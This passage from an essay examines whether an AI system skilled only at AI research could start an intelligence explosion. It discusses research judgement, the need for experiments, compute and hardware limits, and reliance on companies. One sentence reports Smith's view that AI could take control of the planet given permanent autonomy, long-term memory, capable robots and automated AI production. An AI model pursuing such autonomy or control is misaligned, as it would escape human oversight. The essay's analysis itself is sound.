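It would also have to choose which problems to work on. In Smith's account, the mathematician Terence Tao says that AI can try a thousand problems and solve the dozen easiest, while people usually spend months on a few hard ones. This approach works in mathematics, and would work for small AI experiments, because little is lost when an attempt fails. But a full-sized training run is so expensive that a company can afford few failures. A system without good research judgement would waste scarce computing power, much as a Focused researcher might spend years on the wrong approach. In 2026 the original authors rejected papers by AI agents, which suggests that the agents' judgement was still weak.

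Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that progress requires only more intelligence, which ignores the need for experiments. His examples, such as ageing and cancer, need experiments on living things. AI researchers have an easier task because their experiments run on computers, and a system with access to those computers can start its own. AI systems can increasingly direct experiments in biology too. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo, where it proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. But it still needed those experiments, and AI researchers face the shortage of computing power described in the growth models.

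Hardware is the hardest thing for a narrow system to obtain. Better software could get more out of existing chips for a while, but more chips require factories, electricity, money and contracts. Smith thinks AI could already take control of the planet if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots and an automated chain for producing more AI. AI still relies on people for much of what these would provide.

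A company can provide all this for a system that knows only AI research. Its managers can set the goals, buy the chips and decide which experiments to run on them. The system therefore probably doesn't need broad ability for an explosion to begin, although people might become the slowest part of the process. Broad ability would matter more if the system had to continue without them.

An intelligence explosion that began in one subject might spread to others. Customers pay for medicine, law and software, so a company would have good reason to use its AI researcher to build systems for those fields. If the company instead rewarded each generation only for improving the next, it could end up with a machine that was extraordinarily good at AI research but could do little else that customers would pay for.
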